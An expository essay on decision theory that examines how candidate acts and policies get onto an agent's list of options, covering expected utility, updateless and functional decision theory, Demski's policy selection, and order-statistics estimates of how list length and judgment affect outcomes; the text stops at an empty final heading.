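# Where Candidate Policies Come From: Option Generation and Attention in Decision Theory

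## Acts, policies and the list of options that decision theory takes as given

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose in the light of what it believes and what it wants. (An agent here is usually a person, but anything that can deliberate and act will do.) Its standard form is expected utility theory, and the core of that theory, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), is a one-line maxim: under uncertainty, prefer the option with the greatest expected desirability by your own lights. To apply the maxim, an agent needs a list of the ways the world might be (the states), a probability for each state, and a number, the utility, for how well each option would turn out in each state. The expected utility of an option *a* is the average of those numbers, with the probability of each state as its weight:

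EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s*) × U(*a*, *s*), where the sum runs over all states *s*.

(Rival versions of the theory disagree about how the probabilities should depend on the option under consideration. That dispute makes no difference to the simplest cases.)

Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *Sequential Decisions*, use the choice of whether to carry an umbrella as an example. The chance of rain is 0.3. Leaving the umbrella at home has utility 100 on a dry day and 0 in the rain, while carrying it has utility 20 on a dry day and 70 in the rain. Without a forecast, carrying it has an expected utility of 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 20 = 35 and leaving it has 0.7 × 100 = 70, so the agent should leave it.

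The inputs to that calculation were the probabilities, the utilities and the pair "take it, leave it". The formula could not have added another option, such as a raincoat. Expected utility theory in general takes the set of options as given. Savage (1972), whose *The Foundations of Statistics* gave the theory one of its classic formulations, writes **F** for the set of acts available in a situation and proves that if **F** is finite, it contains at least one act to which the agent prefers no other act in **F**. This guarantee covers only the acts in **F**, so if they are all poor, the best of them will be poor too. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, makes the same point about prediction, that someone who knew all of a rational agent's beliefs and desires still could not say what the agent would do without also knowing which alternatives it was meant to compare.

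### From acts to policies

In Savage's example, a cook making an omelette has five good eggs in a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth that may be rotten: break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. One might object that this list leaves out the further decision about what to have for breakfast if a rotten egg ruins the omelette. Savage replies that the list was too short. The single entry "break into bowl" should be replaced by several, such as breaking the egg into the bowl and having toast in case of disaster, or breaking it into the bowl and taking the family to a restaurant in case of disaster. The cook then makes one decision, among rules that already specify what to do if the egg is rotten.

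An *act* is a single thing the agent can do now. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make. A *plan* is a structured group of acts that the agent adopts together for some goal, and it may leave many situations uncovered. Someone who plans to drive to the coast on Saturday has chosen a route and a hotel but probably hasn't decided what to do if the road floods. Not every author distinguishes these terms (Savage speaks of choosing a "policy or plan"), but the difference matters because a plan, unlike a policy, usually has gaps.

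The umbrella-carrier now sees a forecast of sunny, cloudy or rainy before choosing. On dry days, the forecast is sunny with probability 0.7, cloudy with 0.2 and rainy with 0.1. On days when it rains, the probabilities are 0.15, 0.25 and 0.6. The agent can take or leave the umbrella after each of the three forecasts, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 policies.

To find the expected utility of a policy, go through every combination of weather and forecast, let the policy dictate the act, and weight the resulting utility by the probability of the combination. Take the policy of carrying the umbrella only when the forecast is rainy:

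- dry and sunny, umbrella at home: 0.7 × 0.7 × 100 = 49
- dry and cloudy, umbrella at home: 0.7 × 0.2 × 100 = 14
- dry and rainy, umbrella in hand: 0.7 × 0.1 × 20 = 1.4
- rain after a sunny or a cloudy forecast, umbrella at home: 0
- rain after a rainy forecast, umbrella in hand: 0.3 × 0.6 × 70 = 12.6

The total is 77. The policy of carrying it only when the forecast is cloudy does worse. In the same order, its terms are 49 for dry and sunny, 2.8 for dry and cloudy (the agent now carries an umbrella it does not need), 7 for dry and rainy, and 5.25 for rain after a cloudy forecast. The other two combinations contribute nothing, and the total is 64.05. The same arithmetic gives the whole field:

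| Take the umbrella when the forecast is | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| rainy | 77.00 |
| cloudy or rainy | 71.05 |
| never | 70.00 |
| cloudy | 64.05 |
| sunny or rainy | 40.95 |
| always | 35.00 |
| sunny | 33.95 |
| sunny or cloudy | 28.00 |

Having the forecast, and a policy that uses it well, is worth 7 units over ignoring it.

### How many policies there are

Eight policies are manageable, but the number grows quickly because it equals the number of acts raised to the power of the number of distinct observations. Suppose the agent has one yes-or-no choice to make after *n* yes-or-no observations. The observations can come out in 2^*n* different ways, and the policy must settle the choice for each of them, so there are 2^(2^*n*) policies. That is 16 policies for two observations, about 4.3 billion for five, and roughly 10^308 for ten. A machine that checked a billion policies every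 second would need more than 10^291 years to check all the policies for ten observations.

Adding a second decision multiplies the number of policies. In Poole and Mackworth's other example, an agent may hear a report of people leaving a building, can check for smoke, and must then decide whether to call the fire department. There are four rules for when to check, depending on the report. There are 2^8 = 256 rules for when to call, because there are eight combinations of whether the agent had a report, checked, and saw smoke. That makes 4 × 256 = 1,024 policies for two yes-or-no decisions. Most are silly, such as checking only when there is no report and calling when no smoke is visible, but a procedure that goes through the policies one at a time still has to consider them.

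The number of policies overstates the difficulty in one respect, because the umbrella problem can be solved without listing all eight. After a rainy forecast the chance of rain is 0.72, so taking the umbrella is worth 56 and leaving it is worth 28. After a cloudy or sunny forecast, leaving it is better. These three comparisons between two acts give the same policy that ranked first in the table. The algorithm in *Sequential Decisions* works the same way. It starts from the last decision, finds the best act for each thing the agent might know by then, and moves backwards. For ten yes-or-no observations that means 1,024 comparisons, which is trivial for a computer.

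But the shortcut works only if someone has already listed the acts and observations, and if what the agent gets after one observation doesn't depend on what it would have done after another. For example, a sunny day goes no better or worse for someone who would have taken an umbrella if the forecast had been rainy. In some other problems, what the agent would have done after a different observation does affect what it gets.

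Savage had recognized the problem of size long before. He conceded that his "Look before you leap" principle, carried to its logical end, requires a person to envisage every conceivable policy for the rest of his life, in the smallest detail, and to pick one now. He called this "utterly ridiculous" and thought nobody could even plan a picnic or play a game of chess that way. People instead confine their attention to a "small world", a simplified problem in which the principle is workable. Savage said he could not formulate criteria for choosing the small world, and he suspected that the choice depends on judgment and experience for which no sharp general principles exist. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, complains that modern followers of Savage have dropped this restriction and treat the theory as the rational way to choose in all circumstances.

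### Where acts and policies part ways

An *act-level* theory ranks the acts open to the agent now, while a *policy-level* theory ranks whole policies and derives the act from the best one. In the umbrella problem, the agent chooses the same act whether it ranks policies before hearing the forecast or ranks acts afterwards. The standard example in which the two theories disagree comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009).

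Omega, an honest being that can predict what you would do in situations that never arise, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid the $100 on tails. You learn all this after the coin has landed tails, when Omega is asking for the money. You will never meet Omega again.

Rank the acts now open to you and the answer is plain. Paying costs $100 and brings nothing back, while refusing costs nothing. But rank the policies from the standpoint of someone who does not yet know how the coin fell, and the answer flips:

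- the policy of paying on tails: 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950
- the policy of refusing on tails: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $0 = $0

Neither calculation contains a mistake. They differ in what they rank and in whether they use the agent's beliefs before the toss or after seeing tails. On theories called *updateless*, which keep the earlier beliefs, you should pay. The case is possible because, unlike in the umbrella problem, your payoff on heads depends on what you would have done on tails, so you cannot work out the best act for each branch separately and combine the results.

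An agent that had known about the game in advance could have removed the conflict. Nesov imagines a contract with a third party under which the agent forfeits $1,000 if it refuses Omega. Even an agent that considers only the current act would then pay, since losing $100 is better than losing $1,000. Nesov rules this out by stipulating that the agent hears of the game too late to sign a contract.

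One commenter under Nesov's post objected that an opposite being is just as conceivable. "No-mega" gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega and nothing to people who would have paid. Suppose a box contains No-mega with probability *p* and Omega otherwise. Before the box opens, the policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950 × (1 − *p*) and the policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × *p*, so paying is better only if *p* is below about 0.33. Others replied that once Omega is standing in front of you, you have far more reason to believe in Omega than in No-mega, though it is a little awkward for a defender of updateless reasoning to rely on evidence that arrived later. Whether or not that reply succeeds, the objection doesn't change the structure of the case. It shows that a policy's rank depends on all the situations the agent takes seriously in its prior beliefs, including ones that never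 occur.

### Available options and the candidate list

Counterfactual mugging has only two policies worth discussing, and the problem statement gives both. But the agent in the story had never heard of Omega before the coin toss, so it had never considered the policy "pay if Omega asks". One reply in the discussion is that the agent didn't need to commit beforehand, because it can work out on the spot what it would have wanted to commit to. This may be right, but the agent is then using its old beliefs to evaluate a policy it has only now thought of, and something still has to bring that policy to mind.

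In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon observed that models of rational choice treat the set of alternatives as one of the "givens", which constrains the calculation but is not determined by it. His notation has one symbol for all the behaviour alternatives objectively open to the organism and another for the subset that it "considers" or "perceives". The rule of maximising expected value can be applied to either set, and the answers can differ. Here, the *available options* are everything the agent could do or adopt, whether or not it has thought of them. The *candidate list* contains the options it actually compares. In the umbrella problem, an agent whose candidate list holds only "always" and "never" will rank the two correctly, choose "never", and get 70, when 77 was available.

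An agent can also believe it has an option that it lacks. Schwarz describes an agent that believes its options are A and B when they are really A and C. Both B and C have higher expected utility for the agent than A. It seems wrong to call the agent irrational for not doing C, which it does not know it can do, and equally wrong to tell it to do B, which it cannot do.

So choosing takes two steps. *Generation* puts options on the candidate list, and *evaluation* ranks them. Expected utility theory is a theory of evaluation, and the dispute over whether to pay Omega is also about evaluation. In his 1953 draft of the same paper, Simon sketched how the two steps might interact. An agent looks for a good enough alternative among those it is considering. If it finds none, it may search the wider set for more and add them to the list, or it may lower its standards. Simon thought that a more persistent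 organism would rely more on the search. The published version uses chess to show how much selective search can reduce the number of variations a player examines. Eight moves by each side from a middle-game position allow about 10^24 legal variations, but in the two positions Simon tried, a player who looked for clearly won positions and worked towards them had to examine fewer than 100.

That is a reduction by a factor of more than 10^22, and it cannot have come from evaluating and ranking all 10^24 lines. The rules of chess define every legal move, but a person deciding how to live, or what to do if a stranger with a coin turns up, has no such rules. The policies open to them also outnumber the variations of any chess game. Policy-level theories provide a way to compare two policies once both are on the list, but they leave open what puts a policy there and how much depends on it.

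## Theories that choose among policies, and how each obtains its policies

### Dai's updateless theory and its repair

The best-known policy-level theory began as a theory of single outputs. Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm S. The algorithm receives an input X, which contains everything the agent remembers and perceives, and must return an output Y. Dai treats the world as a program that calls S at various points, so choosing an output for X settles what happens wherever the program calls S with X. The agent is unsure which program it lives in and how that program will run. It should return the output Y with the greatest value of

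Σ P_Y(*E*) × U(*E*),

where *E* ranges over the possible histories of the candidate programs and P_Y(*E*) is the probability of *E* on the assumption that S returns Y. The probabilities come from what Dai calls a "mathematical intuition subroutine", and he leaves its workings as an open problem.

The formula does not discard histories that the agent's input has ruled out. In counterfactual mugging, the history in which the coin lands heads still counts after the agent has seen tails, so the agent pays. But the formula compares only single outputs for the one input the agent has received. For simplicity, Dai describes this comparison as a brute-force search, and adds that a real agent would want something cleverer.

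According to the LessWrong wiki's entry *Updateless Decision Theory*, Dai reported in February 2010 that an agent of this kind can fail to coordinate with itself. In his example, Omega copies you and gives the copies the numbers 1 and 2. Each copy sees its own number and chooses A or B without talking to the other. Each copy gets $10 if the letters differ and nothing if they match.

Copy 1 compares "return A on input 1" with "return B on input 1". The better choice depends on what S returns on input 2, which the formula doesn't determine. If copy 1 thinks the other copy is equally likely to choose either letter, A and B are worth $5 each. Copy 1 might break the tie alphabetically, but copy 2 runs the same code and would probably do the same, so both would lose.

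Dai's repair is to rank whole input-output maps. Here there are four:

| On input 1 | On input 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |
| B | B | $0 |

Each copy picks a top-ranked map and looks up the entry for its own number. Two maps tie for first, so the copies still need a common way to break the tie. Otherwise, copy 1 might follow the second row and copy 2 the third, and both would choose A. The tie is easy to break because the copies run the same code and can go through the maps in the same order.

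Some readers thought the repair unnecessary, because an agent that already expected, from its mathematical intuition, that copy 2 would choose B could choose A under the original formula and win. That is true, but whoever builds such an agent has already selected the winning map and encoded it in that intuition.

The wiki's example shows that the original theory can go wrong even without a tie. An agent sees how a coin has landed and chooses between $10 and $20, but gets nothing if its choice differs from the one it would have made had the coin landed the other way. Suppose the agent treats its choice in the other case as independent of its choice now, and thinks it would have chosen $10 with probability *q*. Then the expected value of choosing $10 is 10*q* and that of choosing $20 is 20(1 − *q*), so it chooses $10 whenever *q* is above 2/3. An agent that ranks maps compares "always $20"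 with "always $10" and takes the $20.

The repaired theory therefore ranks every policy. In its simplest form, the agent computes the expected utility of every map before any input arrives, stores the best one, and then looks up its output for each input. This is quick with two inputs and two outputs but impossible in practice with realistic inputs, since the number of maps grows as fast as the number of policies in the previous section. A commenter on the original post proposed an equivalent rule, in which the agent returns the entry that its creator would have written in a giant lookup table, given enough time and computing power to find the best output for every input. Another commenter suggested calling this "pass the buck" decision theory. The name seems about right as a description of how the rule generates policies, because the rule assumes a creator who has already finished the search.

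### Shorter lists: functional and policy-based causal theory

Other theories in this family rank far fewer options. They were developed largaround Newcomb's problem, in which a psychologist who is very good at predicting people offers you $1,000. Last Friday he put $1,000,000 into your bank account if he expected you to refuse the offer, and nothing if he expected you to accept. Causal decision theory, an act-level theory, ranks acts by what they would bring about. Your choice can't change what he deposited, and accepting leaves you $1,000 richer either way, so the theory ranks accepting higher. Yet nearly everyone who refuses ends up with $1,000,000, while nearly everyone who accepts ends up with $1,000.

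Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares designed functional decision theory to recommend refusing. On their theory, the agent shouldn't ask what would happen if it performed an act. It should ask what would happen if the mathematical function that describes its way of deciding had that act as its output. The psychologist's prediction depends on the same function, so supposing a different output also changes the deposit. An Oxford thesis by Barnett, *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, gives the expected utility of an act *a* in a simplified form:

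EU(*a*) = Σ Cr(*o* | do(FDT = *a*)) × U(*o*), where the sum runs over all outcomes *o*.

Cr is the agent's degree of belief, and "do(FDT = *a*)" means we set the function's output to *a* and work out what follows.

The candidate list in this formula has one entry per act, so it is no longer than a causal decision theorist's list. But it is unclear what each entry covers. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a referee report he later published, Schwarz supposes that the function in fact returns B for one problem and B′ for another. When the agent considers what would happen if the function returned A for the first problem, can it assume that the function would still return B′ for the second? If it can, the entries are single outputs, as in Dai's original theory. If it can't, the agent will sometimes choose an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem.

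All but one of the suppositions on the list are also mathematically impossible (leaving ties aside), because a function has exactly one output for a given input. In classical logic anything follows from an impossibility, and Barnett shows how this could wreck the ranking. If the function really returns *a*, the supposition that it returns *b* is a contradiction, from which one can derive that *b* leads to a wonderful outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical, not philosophical, and point out that people manage to reason about unproved mathematical claims. But the list is unusable until someone has said how to suppose each entry.

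Barnett's alternative, policy-based causal decision theory, avoids the impossible suppositions. The agent considers propositions of the form "I am the kind of agent who takes act *a* in decision problem *D*", which may be false but are not contradictory. Schwarz suggests the same supposition in his report. Being that kind of agent causes both the act and an accurate prediction of it, so in Newcomb's problem the policy of refusing the thousand brings the million, and the policy of accepting it brings only the thousand.

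A policy in Barnett's full sense assigns an act to every decision problem. But the agent need not list such policies, because Barnett proposes, at least "for now", to treat all policies that assign the same act to the present problem as one, so an agent with two available acts has only two policies to consider.

Barnett tests this on a case about a gym. Membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to you. If you preregistered last year, you get a $100 discount, but you can't remember whether you did, and your degree of belief that you did is *p*. Signing up is worth $50 if you preregistered and −$50 if you didn't, so its expected value is 100*p* − 50 dollars. With *p* = 0.2 that is −$30, so you shouldn't sign up. Barnett's theory gives the same answer, as long as the only policies on the list are "sign" and "don't sign".

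If the policies are split more finely, the list includes "preregister and then sign". This policy is worth $50, more than any other on the list, and it requires signing today, whatever the value of *p*. The formula and the facts about the gym are the same as before. Barnett argues in defence that someone who is really uncertain about a past act must treat it as outside the policy they now control, so the case itself dictates the coarser list. That may be right about the gym case, but it means that a judgment made before the formula is applied determines what the formula recommends.

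The coarse list also brings back the coordination failure that Dai repaired in his own theory. In his example with two copies, copy 1's candidates are "choose A on seeing 1" and "choose B on seeing 1", and neither specifies what copy 2 does.

### Strategies for every problem, and plans already adopted

Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory goes to the other extreme. Meacham thinks it regrettable if an agent acts differently from how it would have bound itself to act, given an earlier chance to do so. As Barnett reports the theory, a decision problem consists of the agent's current degrees of belief, its utilities and its available acts, and a *comprehensive strategy* is a function that assigns one of the available acts to every such problem. The agent ranks strategies by

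EU(π) = Σ Cr(ICr_*i*) Σ ICr_*i*(*o* : π) × U(*o*),

where the outer sum runs over the initial belief functions ICr_*i* that the agent might have, and the inner sum over outcomes. Initial beliefs are the ones the agent ought to have with no evidence at all. (The colon is deliberately ambiguous between rival accounts of how outcomes depend on the strategy.) Barnett objects that Meacham says little about why beliefs without evidence should govern a choice made with plenty of it.

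Since degrees of belief can differ by arbitrarily small amounts, there are infinitely many decision problems, and nobody could write down a strategy problem by problem. But a rule can describe some strategies, such as "always maximise expected utility by your current beliefs". In practice, then, an agent that applied Meacham's theory would compare only the few strategies for which it had found a short description. The theory is about the best of all strategies, and a short description of that one would be hard to find. Each decision problem also includes a set of available acts, so even a comprehensive strategy takes those acts as given.

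Barnett names the philosopher Edward McClennen among the earlier writers in this vein. McClennen's theory of *resolute choice*, from 1990, concerns agents who face a sequence of decisions. A resolute agent starts by surveying the plans open to it and adopting the best. It then carries out that plan, even when a fresh comparison of acts would favour something else. The candidate plans are the routes through the agent's decision tree, so the quality of the list depends on the quality of the tree.

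Resolution also requires the agent to have adopted a plan. In counterfactual mugging the agent has not adopted one, but Dai's agent still pays, because his theory ranks policies by the agent's earlier beliefs, including policies no one had thought of at the time.

### Demski's policy selection with a logical inductor

The theories so far mostly assume an agent that can calculate without limit. Abram Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) describes an agent whose calculations take time, and it specifies a set of policies for the agent to choose from.

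The agent's beliefs come from a *logical inductor*, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including those it has not yet proved or refuted, and improves them the longer it runs. It works like a betting market. Each statement has a contract that pays $1 if the statement is true, and the contract's price is the statement's probability. The traders are programs that buy and sell these contracts while a theorem prover gradually settles more statements. The inductor sets prices so that no trader that runs within a certain time limit can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. For example, the market cannot keep overpricing a recognisable class of statements, because a trader could keep profiting by selling them.

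An agent facing decision number *n* could simply run this market for *n* steps and take the act with the highest expected utility. But by then the market may know too much. Suppose Omega uses a distant digit of pi in place of a coin. A market that runs long enough will calculate the digit, and an agent that already knows it has lost sees no reason to pay. Demski therefore uses the market twice:

1. Run the market for only *f*(*n*) steps, where *f*(*n*) is much smaller than *n*. Demski suggests the logarithm of *n*, which for *n* = 1,000,000 is about 20 steps (in base 2).
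2. Take a set of programs. Each of them accepts the state that the market will have reached after *n* steps and returns an act. These programs are the policies.
3. Estimate the expected utility of adopting each program, using the prices of the early market, and choose the program with the highest estimate. Now and then, at moments the early market cannot predict, choose a program at random, so that the market learns how the others perform.
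4. Run the market on to step *n*, give its state to the chosen program, and do what the program returns.

After *f*(*n*) steps, the market cannot yet predict the digit of pi. A program that pays Omega therefore looks better than one that refuses, so the agent selects it and later pays. Unlike an agent that stopped thinking at *f*(*n*), the selected program can still use everything the market learns by running longer.

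Demski gives a similar treatment of a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can calculate more than the predictor and so see exactly what the predictor has done. An agent that reasons from its final state of knowledge sees that the boxes' contents are fixed and takes both. If *f*(*n*) is small enough, the predictor can simulate the choice of policy, and the early market still expects the prediction to match that choice. The agent therefore selects a program that predictably leaves the thousand.

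The set of candidate programs grows with *n*, so that it eventually includes the best policy. It mustn't grow too fast, because an agent that picks the program with the highest of many rough estimates will tend to pick one whose estimate is too high. Demski proposes adding programs slowly enough that a trader can spot this pattern and bet against all the programs near the top, lowering their prices. He does not work out the required rate, but he thinks it quite likely that a suitable one exists.

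This is generation by enumeration, in which the agent adds programs to the list at a controlled rate, regardless of the problem it faces. "Eventually" refers to the limit as *n* grows, so it does not guarantee that a decent program is on the list for a given decision. Demski remarks that he would ideally want some structure in the good policies, "rather than just blindly choosing programs".

Demski calls the whole scheme a "dirty trick" for a different reason, which is that it depends on the choice of *f*. If the early market runs too long, it learns things it was supposed not to know, but if it stops too soon, its beliefs are chaotic and it may select a silly program. Demski offers no principle for choosing the right point in between. He can show what the agent will do in the long run, but that behavior takes longer to appear when *f* grows more slowly.

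Having the right program on the list is not enough either. Suppose that crossing a bridge is worth 10 and staying put is worth 5, but a troll blows up the bridge exactly when the agent is choosing at random, which makes crossing worth 0. "Cross" is a very simple program, so the agent has surely listed it. But suppose the early market had a proof that crossing is worth 0. The agent would then cross only when choosing at random, the troll would blow up the bridge, and crossing would be worth 0. So if the claim is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this conditional about a claim can prove the claim itself, and from then on the agent avoids the bridge. Demski had not checked this argument in detail, and Paul Christiano doubted it in the comments. If it is sound, the agent can generate the right program and still evaluate it wrongly.

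### Continuing the search, and letting traders bid

Demski's agent selects a program once for each decision and cannot switch afterward. The program may be able to consider what other programs would do and copy them, but nothing guarantees that. He would prefer an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use without conflicting with its earlier self, but he doubts his approach will produce one.

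Richard Ngo suggested in the comments that an earlier stage of the market could determine how the early stage should choose. Martín Soto replied that extra levels give more protection against learning too much, but also give more control to a stage with almost no information. One would still have to specify how early is early enough. The added stages also provide no new source of programs to select from.

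A more direct approach is to generate policies one after another and keep the best found so far. Dai describes a similar procedure. An agent watches someone draw ten balls, five red and five white, from an urn, and before each draw it must state the probability that the next ball is red. The agent could deduce the best predictions, or it could generate a random function from histories of draws to predictions, compute that function's average score, and repeat. Dai says that after many tries, the agent is likely to have found a function close to the best one.

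The agent would need a very large number of tries. Seven different histories can arise before the first three draws. If the agent picks each prediction uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the chance that all seven fall within 0.1 of the correct value is 0.2^7, or about one in 78,000. Over all ten draws there are 671 histories, and the chance of coming that close on every one is below one in 10^468. These figures overstate the difficulty, because a good average score does not require accuracy on every rare history, but the chances are so small that the conclusion still holds. An agent could do better by making small changes to its best function so far, but "keep improving" does not specify which changes to try or when to stop. Stopping also matters for coordination, because if Dai's two copies searched at random and separately, they could settle on different winning maps and both lose.

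In Demski's scheme, the traders in the market bet on how well the listed programs would perform. Another option is to let each trader bid to have its own policy adopted, then reward it according to the outcome. Traders with good policies would then have a reason to propose them, and traders that repeatedly proposed bad ones would run out of money.

In counterfactual mugging, refusing to pay wins the auction if the traders bid for acts after the coin has landed tails, so the agent behaves like an act-level reasoner, whereas paying wins if they bid for policies before the toss. But rewards are hard to settle when traders bid for policies. If the coin lands tails, the trader that proposed paying takes a loss, whatever the policy would have earned on heads. That trader would profit over a long run of such games, but Omega may offer only one. The market would also need a way to judge the policies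 that lost the auction, since nobody sees how they would have done.

The market also does not explain where the traders' proposals come from. The traders in a logical inductor are programs taken from an enumeration, like Demski's policies. An auction could usefully direct money towards the programs that propose good policies, but only if those programs are already in the enumeration.

### Whether an agent should evaluate policies at all

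A theory has no need to obtain policies if the right thing to evaluate is the act, as Schwarz argues with an example. Suppose you have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and you can keep it quiet by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely good, though not perfect, at predicting who will pay, and you know you will never be in such a situation again. According to functional decision theory, you should refuse, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz finds this insane, since you are already being blackmailed and avoiding it is no longer an option.

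Whether refusing is the better policy depends on how accurately the blackmailer predicts who would pay. Suppose that ruin costs $10,000 and paying the blackmailer costs $1, and that someone who would refuse is blackmailed with probability *e*, while someone who would pay is blackmailed with probability 1 − *e*. Refusing then costs 10,000*e* dollars on average and paying costs 1 − *e* dollars, so refusing is better only if *e* is below about one in 10,000. With a sufficiently good predictor, the two sides do disagree, and Schwarz admits that neither can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

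Schwarz's objection is partly about the candidate list. A policy gets credit for outcomes in situations that the agent can no longer affect, so Schwarz thinks it does not belong on the list with the acts that are actually open to the agent. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* he takes the same position on sequences of acts. Causal decision theory can lead an agent to make two choices that together do worse than another pair the agent could have identified in advance. Schwarz does not see this as a problem, because he asks only that an agent do as well as it can in its present situation.

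He accepts that, in a world like ours, purely selfish agents might do better over a lifetime with functional decision theory. An engineer who wanted an agent to prosper might have reason to build one that refuses blackmail. But the engineer could also build a causal decision theorist with a strong sense of pride, who would rather be ruined along with the blackmailer than give in. That agent refuses because of what it wants, and it evaluates only acts.

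Defenders of updateless theories would naturally reply that a decision problem contains more than one moment of choice. A way of deciding should be tested by its average results over the whole problem, including the stage where someone predicts it. An agent who refuses blackmail rarely reaches the moment Schwarz describes, so a bad result there should count for little. An agent's choices at different moments also normally serve a common purpose, and good advice shouldn't set them against one another by telling an agent who wants to be known for refusing blackmail to pay.

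Schwarz could answer that this replaces the question of what to do with the question of what sort of agent to build, and I think the dispute stands roughly there.

The reply also has a drawback that its defenders acknowledge. An act-level theory needs only the agent's present beliefs, while an updateless theory also needs a prior, and someone has to specify what that prior contains, including which mathematical truths are already in it.

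### Whether act-level theories have the same problem

Act-level theories do no better at generating options, since they also take their list of acts as given. One of Barnett's test cases, taken from Derek Parfit, shows how much can depend on that list. An armed robber threatens to shoot your children one by one unless you open the safe. If you open it, he may kill all of you so that you can't report his car. If you refuse, he will probably kill a child to show that he means it. But you have a drug that makes people very irrational for a while, and you take it. Threats no longer work on you, so the robber's best option is to flee.

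Barnett assumes that the only options are giving up the gold, refusing, and taking the drug. Given these options, an act-level theorist and a policy-level theorist both take the drug. The hard part was thinking of that option, which neither theory would have helped them do.

Policies make the problem larger because a policy specifies an act for each situation. Barnett's use of one policy per act removes this difference only by leaving out the other situations. A further difference concerns when the agent thinks of an option. Adding an act to the list cannot make the best act on it worse if the agent evaluates acts correctly and searching uses no resources. The same is true of a list of policies that stays the same in every situation, but not of one that depends on what the agent has observed.

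In the wiki's coin example, the agent gets nothing if its answers for heads and tails would differ. Suppose that only "always $10" occurs to the agent after heads, but it also thinks of "always $20" after tails. It ranks its candidates correctly both times, says "$10" on heads and "$20" on tails, and gets nothing either way. If "always $20" had never occurred to it, it would have received $10.

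## How far the candidate list decides the outcome

### Deleting one policy

Suppose the coin in counterfactual mugging has landed tails, Omega asks for $100, and the agent has only $20 in its wallet. A friend nearby would lend the rest, but the agent doesn't think of borrowing, so its candidate list holds only the policy of refusing on tails. The agent then refuses whether it follows an updateless theory or causal decision theory, and its behaviour doesn't show which. If paying were also on the list, the updateless agent would pay and the causal agent would refuse, and the updateless agent's policy would be worth $4,950 more in expectation before the toss.

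Now let *g* be the probability that the agent is someone who would think of borrowing. An updateless agent can expect $4,950 × *g* from the game. An act-level agent can expect nothing, because it refuses whether or not it thinks of borrowing. If *g* is 0.1, switching from the act-level theory to the updateless one is worth $495, and raising *g* to 1 afterwards is worth another $4,455. But the agent gains nothing if it keeps the act-level theory or if *g* stays at 0. Its expected payoff is *g* multiplied by what its theory earns when it would think of borrowing, so the value of improving generation depends on how good evaluation already is, and vice versa.

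This case overstates how much option generation matters, because only one policy is good and the agent misses it. A list usually contains several acceptable options, so the loss from a missing one is smaller.

### Longer lists, better judgment and better proposals

Suppose an agent's candidates are *n* independent draws from the available options, whose true values follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If the agent evaluates perfectly, it gets the best of the *n*, which on average is worth μ + σ × *m_n*. Here *m_n* is the expected largest of *n* draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives an exact formula, which for the largest draw becomes

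*m_n* = *n* ∫ *x* Φ(*x*)^(*n*−1) φ(*x*) d*x*.

φ(*x*) is the height of the curve at *x*, and Φ(*x*) is the share of the curve to the left of *x*. For the winner to have value *x*, one of the *n* draws must land there and the other *n* − 1 must fall below it. The result is 0 for one candidate, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

Real evaluators make mistakes. Let *r* be the correlation between the agent's estimates and the true values, and suppose the two are jointly normal. An option whose estimate is one standard deviation above average then has a true value that is, on average, only *r* standard deviations above average. The expected value of the agent's choice is therefore

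μ + *r* × σ × *m_n*.

The table gives the gain over an average option, *r* × *m_n*, in standard deviations.

| Correlation *r* | 2 candidates | 10 candidates | 100 candidates | 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.77 | 1.25 | 1.62 |
| 0.8 | 0.45 | 1.23 | 2.01 | 2.59 |
| 1.0 | 0.56 | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 |

A perfect judge with two candidates does worse than a mediocre one (*r* = 0.5) with ten. A longer list can therefore make up for poor judgment, but each added candidate helps less as the list grows. Going from 10 candidates to 100 improves the outcome about as much as going from 2 to 10, but takes 90 new candidates instead of 8. A perfect judge with 10 candidates still does better than a judge with 100 whose *r* is below about 0.61.

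Lengthening the list helps most when it is short and the agent can tell good options from bad. Better judgment helps more as the list grows, and doesn't help when there is only one candidate. Improving the generator's average proposal raises μ, and the gain doesn't depend on *n* or *r*. This is usually the best improvement for an agent with a short list or poor judgment. An agent with *r* = 0.5 and ten candidates would need about 3,000 candidates to match the effect of raising the average proposal by one standard deviation. With *r* = 0.2, it would need more than ten billion.

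A generator whose proposals are worse on average can still lead to a better choice if their spread σ is larger. Suppose generator A's proposals have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while B's have mean −0.5 and standard deviation 2. A is better if each generator makes only one proposal. If each makes ten and the one judged best is chosen, its expected value is 1.54*r* for A and 3.08*r* − 0.5 for B, so B is better whenever *r* is above about 0.32.

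All these figures are for independent candidates. They overstate the value of a long list when its candidates are similar, and people who brainstorm often produce variations on one idea. If the values of any two candidates have a correlation of 0.75, the differences among the candidates are only half as large as among independent ones, and so is the gain from picking the best. On average, the best of a hundred such candidates is worth less than the best of ten independent ones.

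The bell curve is also an assumption. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of ten candidates averages 0.91, and another ninety add only 0.08. If a few options are enormously better than the rest, the hundredth candidate may be worth more than everything before it. Policies may often fit this second case, since most ways to respond to ten observations are silly and a few are very good.

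### What one more candidate adds

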